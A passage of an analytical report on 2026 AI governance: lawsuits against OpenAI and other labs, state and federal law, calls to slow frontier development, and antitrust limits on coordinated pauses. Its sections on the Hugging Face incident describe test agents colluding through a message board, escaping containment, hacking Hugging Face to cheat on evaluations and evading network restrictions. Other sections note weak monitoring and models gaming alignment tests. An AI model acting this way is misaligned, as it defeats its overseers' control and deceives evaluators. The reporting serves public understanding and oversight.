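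On 28 September Uthmeier asked the court for a temporary order while the case continued. Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* reported that the order would stop OpenAI from developing AI models without guardrails from a third party and from offering ChatGPT to minors. His motion cites the Hugging Face attack, an agent's unauthorised access to an Australian health department site, and a report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reported that most of the incidents examined so far had caused no known harm outside the companies.

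Uthmeier challenged Altman to join the request if he had meant what he said about slowing down. A court order would bind OpenAI more tightly than a speech, but it would leave its rivals free to carry on. OpenAI replied that it wanted policies that "apply to the entire AI industry — not just one company". That answer suits OpenAI's interests, but it is also a fair point about companies in a race. The court had not ruled on the motion by mid-November. OpenAI did pause training of its most capable models that autumn, but it says the pause began on 20 September, eight days before Uthmeier filed the motion.

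California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November after a two-month investigation of the Hugging Face attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control, but "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and missed signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

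Bonta enforces SB 53, but the title of his complaint instead cites the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. These laws help him because they let a judge order a company to change how it works. He also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations. The fines are $2,500 per violation for each of the two OpenAI entities he is suing, so the total depends on what the court counts as a violation. It would be $400,000 if the court counted 80 incidents and $5 billion if it counted a million deceived customers.

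Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI's spokesman said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major laboratory has identified. He added that OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports on the incident. That may persuade a judge that an order is less urgent, but it doesn't answer the claim that OpenAI's earlier assurances were false.

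### Using the companies' warnings against them

On 12 November, four non-profits (Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI) filed a lawsuit in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

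The non-profits also rely on California's unfair competition law, alleging that five practices are unlawful. Two are using AI to improve itself repeatedly and building AI that matches or far exceeds human intelligence. The other three are releasing systems that could cause a catastrophe, break into other people's computers or slip out of their developers' control. A private group can sue under this law only if it lost money or property because of the conduct, and the non-profits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers. They also argue that the companies are a public nuisance.

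The complaint quotes executives to show that their companies knew of the danger. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), it includes Altman's 2015 remark that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world" and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of about a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". As of the day after the filing, no company had responded in court and no judge had ruled. Another lawsuit accuses some of the same companies of illegally agreeing to slow AI development.

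The non-profits' case is difficult because a judge would have to rule that building a whole class of technology is unlawful, though no legislature has banned it, and then decide which models count as new. Bonta's case is narrower and looks easier to win, because courts often decide whether a company misled the public about its own conduct.

The two suits also give companies different incentives. A company can protect itself from a deception claim by describing its safety work accurately, but its easiest protection from a suit that uses its warnings as evidence is to stop warning people. Companies used to risk little by issuing shared warnings, and these lawsuits could raise that risk without making anyone more careful.

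### Will companies write vaguer plans?

A company that could be fined for breaking a precise promise has good reason to make a vague one. Early evidence that companies respond this way is mixed. Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and called some of its aims "public goals" rather than "hard commitments", which would make it harder to punish for missing them. But Anthropic gave other reasons for the rewrite, so the timing is only weak evidence that the law prompted it. OpenAI, by contrast, published specific risk tiers in May 2026. Within four months a watchdog was using them against the company, which may lead it to be less specific in future.

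SB 53 partly guards against this by listing the subjects that a framework must cover. A company must say how it decides which capabilities are dangerous, and it must publicly explain any important change to its framework. But these rules do less to prevent vague promises. A company could cover every subject and promise only to take "appropriate" measures. The chemical industry's pollution code had the same problem, and outside auditors didn't solve it.

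A better safeguard is an official who can reject a weak plan, as the Securities and Exchange Commission can reject the brokers' rules. In AI, the EU's AI Office comes closest, since it can judge a company's plan against the duties in the AI Act and demand further measures. New York's new office may be able to fill in some details through its rules. The objection is strongest in California, where the attorney general has to work with the plan the company wrote.

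### Whether federal law will displace state law

Congress can override, or pre-empt, state laws on AI. Supporters of pre-emption argue that AI is a national industry and that companies shouldn't have to follow dozens of conflicting rules. President Trump took this view in an executive order on 11 December 2025, in which he told federal agencies to challenge state laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard". He warned in the order of "50 discordant State" standards, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

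The complaint about conflicting rules is fairly weak for frontier safety, because New York deliberately copied much of California's law. Davis Polk notes that New York's regulator can also accept federal standards for incident reporting in place of its own. There is also no national standard yet for state laws to obstruct. In November 2025 a bipartisan group of 36 state attorneys general urged Congress not to use that year's defence bill to pre-empt state AI laws (California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025)). Congress left pre-emption out of the bill.

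An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself. Federal agencies have to persuade a court that the law is invalid, or Congress has to pass a law that displaces it. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that by mid-November 2026 Congress had not passed a pending comprehensive AI bill, although OpenAI and Anthropic supported it. Democrats, who stress the need to regulate AI, had just won back control of Congress in the midterm elections. That makes a federal law more likely but doesn't determine how it would affect state laws.

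A federal law could replace the state fines with larger ones and give a federal agency power to reject weak plans. It could also displace SB 53 and the RAISE Act without requiring companies to follow their own frameworks. Many of the promises that American companies have made would then be enforceable only under general consumer law and the EU's rules.

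## AI companies call for a joint slowdown, July to November 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the U.S. government to support "an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" needed to slow AI down. They weren't yet asking for a slowdown itself. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. They thought that companies might soon automate AI research and that progress could then outpace anyone's ability to control the results.

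The signatories turned to the government because every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. One signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". A public statement can help if companies are in the stag hunt described earlier, where each is willing to be careful if it expects its rivals to be. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed partly because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. But the signatories promised nothing, and few could have committed their employers.

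### The attack on Hugging Face

The same month, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could attack software. It intended most of the agents to work alone and without internet access. Some tasks were so hard that none of its models had ever solved them. Agents that got stuck began leaving messages for one another on an internal server, which they also used to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, mainly to find information that would help them cheat on the test. OpenAI noticed on 19 July, about a week after the break-in, and disclosed its role two days later. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called the attack a "warning shot".

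OpenAI let two outside organisations investigate: METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Their three researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). Greenblatt, one of the three, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that OpenAI gave them about 1,300 records of agents' work, including written reasoning, and that they took no payment. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board to help each other cheat, and that 700 had joined the attack.

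The investigation's scope was limited to the agents' behaviour, almost entirely between 7 and 13 July, and excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its planned fixes and how far the intruders got. But agents had been using such message boards since May, and they kept breaking into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a full investigation of such an incident, including its root causes, could take weeks or months.

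Anthropic searched its own records and in July disclosed three less serious incidents. In August, while gathering records to share with METR, it realised that its search had missed some records, and it found a fourth incident among them (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). It then searched about 481 million records and found no other incidents as serious. Anthropic might have missed the fourth incident if it hadn't been preparing to share records with an outside organisation.

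### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that two things had convinced him AI companies must slow down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face attack, which had shown him what a swarm of agents might do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

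Amodei did not want to stop training models. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful ones. Current models can teach them a lot, so he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives a team of outsiders ongoing, employee-like access. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models.
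2. **Coordination among democracies.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult, and Amodei wants an antitrust waiver for it, according to Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the other side complies.

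Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, embedded evaluators, which doesn't itself slow development. It is a sensible place to start, because a company has little reason to trust an agreement to slow down if nobody can check what its rivals are doing.

### What the other leaders promised

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already raised the idea of a voluntary pause with rivals at a staff meeting (Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026)). On the day Amodei's essay came out, Altman replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." He called embedded evaluators "a great idea" and added that "we will do the same" (Reece's *Pacing the frontier* (2026)). He also said that focusing on safety would have a cost but would be worth it (Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026)).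 Altman did not commit OpenAI to any specific step on pacing. Outsiders could check whether the company brought in embedded evaluators as he promised, although he gave no date or terms.

Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, reports that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" and points out that Anthropic is a major customer of Musk's data centres. Musk's reply contained no promise. Google DeepMind's leadership also endorsed pacing that month. Some Google researchers had gone into more detail when they signed the July statement. Laura Weidinger, for example, warned against "a mindless race" in which nobody could be sure that AI was safe, well governed or good for the public. But the researchers were speaking for themselves and could not commit Google.

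### What the companies gave up

Rivals can learn more from actions that set back a company's own work than they could from these replies. OpenAI acted first, announcing in August that it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks. In this stage of training, models learn by trial and error. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller-scale training and testing continued.

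On 20 September an OpenAI agent got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes. The Chinese newspaper 北京商报 reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that the company had stopped training and testing its newest models and said it would not restart the training run involved. OpenAI later said the pause lasted until 1 October. It also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the company's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

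Anthropic responded to its own incidents by moving about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work and suspending non-essential training, according to 北京商报. In November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had also delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. It wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what its developers intend.

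The company had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making future models more capable.

| Action | What the company gave up | Who could verify it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | Two weeks of some training, and longer for its largest run | Outsiders mostly had OpenAI's word for it |
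| OpenAI's September pause | Eleven days of work on its newest models, and one training run | Outsiders mostly had OpenAI's word for it |
| OpenAI holding back GPT-6.1 Astra | Sales of a finished model | Customers could see that it was not on sale, but not why |
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Secrecy and staff time | The evaluators, within the access Anthropic allows |
| Anthropic's training delay | At least six weeks on its next model | Embedded evaluators, if Anthropic shows them its training schedule |
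| Anthropic's limits on release | Sales of new frontier models | Customers |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Two weeks' use of each new frontier model in capabilities research | Embedded evaluators, if Anthropic shows them how its researchers use models |

Neither company made any of these actions depend on its rivals. This is more surprising at Anthropic, which delayed alone even though its safety policy since February had contained no promise to delay in a close race with a careless rival. Amodei thinks the race is close. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes him as calling six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart".

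The delay may have been expensive. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter, or about $1.3 billion a week. If the next model would raise its revenue by 10%, launching it six weeks late would cost about $800 million in revenue. But better security also protects Anthropic's most valuable asset from theft, so rivals can't easily tell how much of the delay was a sacrifice and how much was work Anthropic needed to do anyway.

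OpenAI's pauses are weaker evidence of restraint because both followed a loss of control over its agents, which even a company that cared only about money might have stopped to fix. Amodei says no such incident prompted Anthropic's delay. Siddiqui reports that OpenAI was also so short of computing power in September that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A pause in training may have freed some chips to serve customers.

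### Six weeks of delay may buy two or three days

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose racing scenario Gan used, estimates that Anthropic's delay postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The estimate comes from comparing what happens with and without the delay in the group's model of how AI speeds up its own development.

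The effect is so small because Anthropic postponed one training run but continued its research. Its staff could keep looking for better methods, with help from existing models, and use what they found when the run began.

In the same model, the 14-day wait would have a larger effect, because it applies to every new AI model and so repeatedly delays the research itself. If Anthropic kept the wait in place while AI increasingly took over AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later.

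These figures are uncertain, and Lifland's group wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, so it is inclined to find smaller steps inadequate. But the group doesn't dismiss everything Anthropic does, since the 14-day wait scores much better in its model. The number of days also isn't the only measure of success. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its next model much harder to steal, the delay will have been worthwhile even if AI advances almost as fast as before.

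### What METR could and couldn't check

In its August risk report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) then reviewed the estimate in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but they thought this was mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

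They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. From examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also suspected that the company's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

METR arranged this review before Anthropic promised employee-like access, and its researchers called the review "relatively lightweight". They saw only the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither. They could judge whether Anthropic's evidence supported its conclusion, but not whether the evidence was accurate or complete.

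In the same risk report, Anthropic disclosed that its filters against helping people make biological weapons did not run on 133 million chats between contractors and its models from May 2025 to April 2026. The filters were part of the safeguards Anthropic had announced in May 2025. A reviewer who reads only what a company writes depends on the company to notice such a failure and admit it.

METR had much more access for two assessments it published in November. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk had been low, but METR thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated AI research. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most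 of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this was to avoid helping other AI developers move faster.

That is a fair reason, and utilities rarely faced this problem when they inspected one another's reactors. But the redactions mean rivals have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they can't see. METR also acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently.

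Some critics don't think METR is independent enough to deserve that trust. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, points out that METR shares a research centre with some AI companies' staff and that some METR staff have close friends at those companies, as METR discloses. He also thinks METR is too small for the job. His best argument is that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks, but banks can't remove those supervisors.

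Even if evaluators were more independent, the science would still limit what they could check. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" implies more than the science can yet support. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control. Models may also do well on alignment tests only because their training taught them how to pass. For now, embedded evaluators would probably be better at checking what a company does than whether its models are safe. For example, they could confirm that a training run started six weeks late, which is the kind of fact rivals would need in an agreement to slow down.

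### Five principles for a law

In his November essay, Amodei proposed that Congress require much of this from every frontier company. His outline has five principles:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and they publicly disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, test the models.
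3. Companies give embedded evaluators roughly employee-like access.
4. After developing a much more capable model, a company waits before using it to improve future models. The wait might be 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could make it much longer.
5. The law limits the pace of the frontier itself. Amodei favours blocking models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

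Amodei also wants the government to be able to stop a company from releasing a model, or using it internally, if the risk to the public is unacceptable. A law like this would remove much of the competitive disadvantage of being careful, at least among American companies, because Anthropic's rivals would have to wait too.

Lifland supports the first three principles and likes the waiting period but wants it longer. His group estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait, starting in January 2027 and applying to every model improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

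He disagrees with Amodei about thresholds and would rather cap the computing power that companies spend on AI research. A cap seems easier to enforce than a threshold, because an official can measure computing power but would have to judge whether safety had improved enough.

Amodei wants any federal law to mainly set minimum standards that states can exceed in most areas, and he does not want it to weaken companies' liability for harm. This would preserve most of the state laws described earlier. However, Anthropic's draft federal bill, which leaked before the essay came out, would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, was not sure it was better than no bill. The bills Anthropic lobbies for will be better evidence of its position than the essay.

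### Would a slowdown suit the companies?

Berkowitz reports that the investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of making a case to "stop open source" and concentrate power in Anthropic. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, also suspects a commercial motive, because spending billions on a race to build the biggest model may not be the best sales pitch.

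These critics may be right about the motive, but a company is also more likely to stick to a slowdown that saves it money. The more serious worry is that leading companies will write rules that cost smaller competitors more than they cost the leaders. A company that already has embedded evaluators loses little if the law requires everyone to have them. This is a good reason to have someone other than Anthropic draft the law, but it doesn't justify rejecting evaluators.

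Other critics think Anthropic is sincere but is doing far too little. Amodei hopes to start a "race to the top", in which rivals copy Anthropic's good practices to compete for staff and customers. He admits that this works best for the leading company and that leading speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate", so he doubts that spreading them is worth speeding up the field.

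### The argument about China

The most common objection to an American slowdown is that China would catch up. Amodei takes this seriously and says democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. His answer, which Mowshowitz summarises and accepts, is that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back. Anthropic's policy chief, for example, called for a ban on selling the most advanced chips to China.

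This answer works for the steps companies have taken so far. Suppose American companies lead Chinese ones by nine months. If every American company copied Anthropic's six-week delay and lost the full six weeks, they would give up about 15% of that lead. By the AI Futures Project's estimate, they would give up only a few days.

The answer doesn't work for a slowdown of several years, which Lifland thinks is necessary to make the risk very small. He agrees that the American lead is much shorter than that, but concludes that the United States needs an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that America is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

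The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies*, a response to an earlier essay by Amodei, also argues that democracies can't govern such a danger alone. It proposes a United Nations process to work out how to verify what countries do with frontier AI.

Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how long it will take to make powerful AI safe. If a year or two is enough, as Amodei hopes, American companies' lead might give them much of that time, and a treaty would be a useful addition. If it takes much longer, no promise among American companies can provide enough time, however binding it is. The White House made a small start on Amodei's third step in September, when it moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

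## Whether competition law lets AI companies agree to slow down

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei urged AI companies to coordinate a slowdown, four customers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), alleging that the companies had agreed to one. American competition law (usually called antitrust law) lets a company slow down by itself for almost any reason, but it is much stricter about rivals slowing down together, because customers usually suffer when rivals stop competing.

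### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits "every contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so courts strike down only unreasonable restraints. A plaintiff must show that rivals made an agreement and that it unreasonably limited competition.

Companies can form an agreement without signing anything or meeting in secret. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the manager of a cinema chain wrote to eight film distributors, naming all eight in each letter, and asked them to impose minimum ticket prices on competing cinemas. The distributors largely went along. The Supreme Court found a conspiracy without proof that they had discussed the plan, because each took part knowing that it involved the others. But rivals may also act alike for separate reasons. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly*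 (2007), the Court rejected a complaint that alleged little more than similar behaviour by telephone companies.

Courts treat a few kinds of agreement, such as price-fixing, as illegal "per se", meaning that they don't consider justifications. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms. Customers can recover three times what they lost, and executives who fix prices can go to prison.

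US antitrust law usually treats agreements to limit output like price-fixing. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, quotes the Supreme Court's statement to this effect in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984). That case concerned televised college football, and the Court still applied the rule of reason because sports teams have to agree on some things to play at all. AI companies can build models without agreeing on anything, so they would struggle to claim the same exception.

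Companies that share safety research can still compete using what they learn, but if they agree on how fast their models may improve, they stop competing over much of what customers pay for. In 1969, the Justice Department accused American carmakers of making a similar agreement to hold back pollution controls. The carmakers settled without admitting it. AI companies could argue that slowing down would delay a danger rather than a protection, but courts have been unsympathetic to that sort of argument.

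### Why safety is a poor defence

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court considered a professional society's rule against competitive bidding. The engineers argued that competing on price would lead to poor work and endanger the public. The Court rejected this defence without deciding whether they were right. It called the defence a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. The Court said that an industry that thinks competition is too dangerous should ask Congress for an exemption.

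The AI companies' argument for slowing down together closely resembles the one the engineers made. Felstead thinks a court might be more charitable to AI companies because the risks are catastrophic and would fall largely on people who aren't their customers. But a collapsing bridge can also kill people who didn't hire the engineer, so the difference is mainly one of scale. LawAI's *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* points out that some Supreme Court opinions have allowed professions' own standards to be judged under the rule of reason. However, AI developers aren't obviously a profession, and the engineers lost despite belonging to one.

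### What government supervision changes

Two cases about the New York Stock Exchange show how an industry can lawfully restrain its members. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange ordered its members to cut their private telephone lines to two securities dealers in Texas, without giving the dealers a hearing or an explanation. The exchange argued that Congress had told it to regulate itself. The Supreme Court agreed that self-regulation could justify some restraints, but not this one. The SEC had no power to review how the exchange treated individual dealers, so antitrust law was the only check on unfair treatment.

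The exchange's members had also agreed on minimum commissions for trading shares, which would be plain price-fixing in most industries. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Court held that antitrust law did not apply, because Congress had given the SEC power over commission rates and the SEC had actively used it.

A government agency that supervises an industry's promises can therefore protect them legally as well as enforce them. The SEC's supervision makes FINRA's rules harder for brokers to ignore and also helps protect those rules from antitrust claims. But the agency can also end an agreement it no longer likes. The SEC had already abolished fixed commissions by the time the Court decided *Gordon*.

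### Three agreements AI companies might make

A shared database of incidents, such as agents escaping from a test, would not limit any company's output, so a court would very probably apply the rule of reason, and the companies could easily explain the benefit. The legal danger is that the reports might also contain commercially sensitive information. Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) describes a case in which turkey producers allegedly exchanged confidential price data through a benchmarking service and used it to cut supply and raise prices. An incident report that revealed when a rival planned to launch its next model could help AI companies do something similar. An independent body could hold the reports and remove launch dates, training schedules and prices.

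Even fairly safe cooperation makes company lawyers nervous. One example is cooperation against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's outputs. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that antitrust concerns had made the Forum's members cautious about discussing how to detect distillation, and that they had not discussed how to counter it at all. The fear is probably real, though antitrust law is also a convenient excuse for a company that would rather not help its rivals. Some critics think the lawyers are right to worry, and an article in ProMarket warns that an alliance of AI companies to share security information could violate section 1.

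Agreeing on a common test before release is legally a little riskier. The Mercatus Center, a research centre that generally favours free markets, argues that courts should ordinarily judge safety testing and standards under the rule of reason. OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models in 2025, but only models they had already released. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that fear of regulators may explain why they left out unreleased models.

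The antitrust risk depends largely on what happens when a model fails the test. If each company decides for itself, the test is mostly a way to gather information. If they all promise not to release a model that fails, they are agreeing to keep products off the market, and whoever writes the test can shut out a competitor, as has happened with other safety standards. Makers of steel electrical conduit once recruited 230 people to join a standards association and vote against allowing plastic conduit in its safety code. The proposal to allow it failed by 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court held that antitrust law applied to the steel makers' conduct. A test written by independent experts would be easier to defend than one written by the leading AI companies.

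The riskiest of the three agreements is a joint six-month cap on the computing power each company uses for training. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training, and no company paused. To make a cap work, the companies would want a contract with a set limit, a way to check compliance and penalties for cheating. A court could well hold that contract illegal per se as an agreement to limit output.

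Felstead's *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) compares several versions of a scheme, proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a company pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities and rivals pause work on similar models. If each company decides independently whether to pause, the legal risk is low, but companies have little reason to expect their rivals to follow. If they sign a contract with one another, the risk is much greater. As a compromise, each company could sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would run the tests and order the pauses. Felstead considers this easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still stop another company's work.

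The features that make a promise binding also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement. A precise limit shows what they agreed to, and an inspector's records show that they carried it out. If the agreement is illegal, courts generally won't enforce it, so a company whose customers sue it over the limit might still be unable to sue a rival that broke it.

The companies would also have to comply with EU competition law. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty prohibits agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment", and a cap on training fits that description fairly well. It allows exceptions for agreements that promote technical or economic progress and share the benefits with consumers. EU guidance favours joint research between companies with complementary skills, as Felstead notes, but companies would find it harder to show that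 a cap on research promotes technical progress.

### The customers' lawsuit

The four customers suing in *Buist v. Anthropic* pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent other paying subscribers across the country. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), they allege that the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They cite no internal documents and don't claim that the companies' safety concerns are fake.

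The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay of 12 September as the offer and his rivals' statements as acceptance (Levine, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*). Musk and Altman publicly agreed with Amodei that day, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the essay the right path forward. On 15 September, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already been working together for several weeks.

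Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", and Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption before starting work. According to Stan, the plaintiffs also argue that Amodei's request shows the companies knew they were coordinating, and that going ahead without a waiver shows intent. This seems harsh on Amodei, since a company that asks whether something is legal is behaving better than one that doesn't.

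The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own, Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They also don't object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They want triple damages, a jury trial and an order ending the alleged agreement.

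The plaintiffs' theory of harm is unusual because subscription prices did not rise. They argue that subscribers pay partly for continuing improvements, so a slowdown gives them less for the same price. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 50 million people pay $20 a month and that a slowdown makes the service worth 5% less to them for six months. Each loses $6, or $300 million altogether, and triple damages would come to $900 million. But the plaintiffs concede, according to Levine, that the alleged agreement has not yet affected any product, though they say it has already changed what the companies choose to invest in and release.

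By 3 October no company had responded in court and no judge had ruled on the claims. The responses were due in mid-October, and the first case conference is scheduled for 23 December. The companies' most obvious defence is that they never agreed to anything. Musk promised nothing, and Altman promised only embedded evaluators. The distributors in *Interstate Circuit*, by contrast, knew about the plan and carried it out. The companies can also argue that nobody has yet received a worse product.

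On the public evidence, the companies should have the stronger argument, because the plaintiffs have to prove an agreement from non-binding statements. Lehane's remark about several weeks of joint work may cause the companies more trouble. If the judge lets the case proceed, the plaintiffs can demand records of those meetings, which might show harmless discussions of safety testing or something closer to a joint schedule.

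The threat of such lawsuits may also help explain why neither OpenAI nor Anthropic made its pauses that autumn conditional on what its rivals did. Acting alone is the safest course under antitrust law, though a conditional promise might do more to persuade rivals to hold back too.

### The request for an exemption

AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The request is broader than Amodei's narrow waiver for conversations. In business slang, a moat is anything that keeps competitors out. If only the leaders slowed down, smaller companies would have a chance to catch up, so the "moat-digging" charge is fairer if an exemption also let the leaders write standards for everyone else.

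Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), doubts that the companies are sincere, because they ask for more safety regulation while also seeking an antitrust exemption to agree on limits themselves (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). But the two requests are compatible, because a company that is afraid to slow down alone could reasonably want either a law that binds its rivals or permission to make a deal with them. Ferguson's suspicion would be better justified if the companies got the exemption and then lobbied against the regulation. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) more bluntly call the request a ruse.

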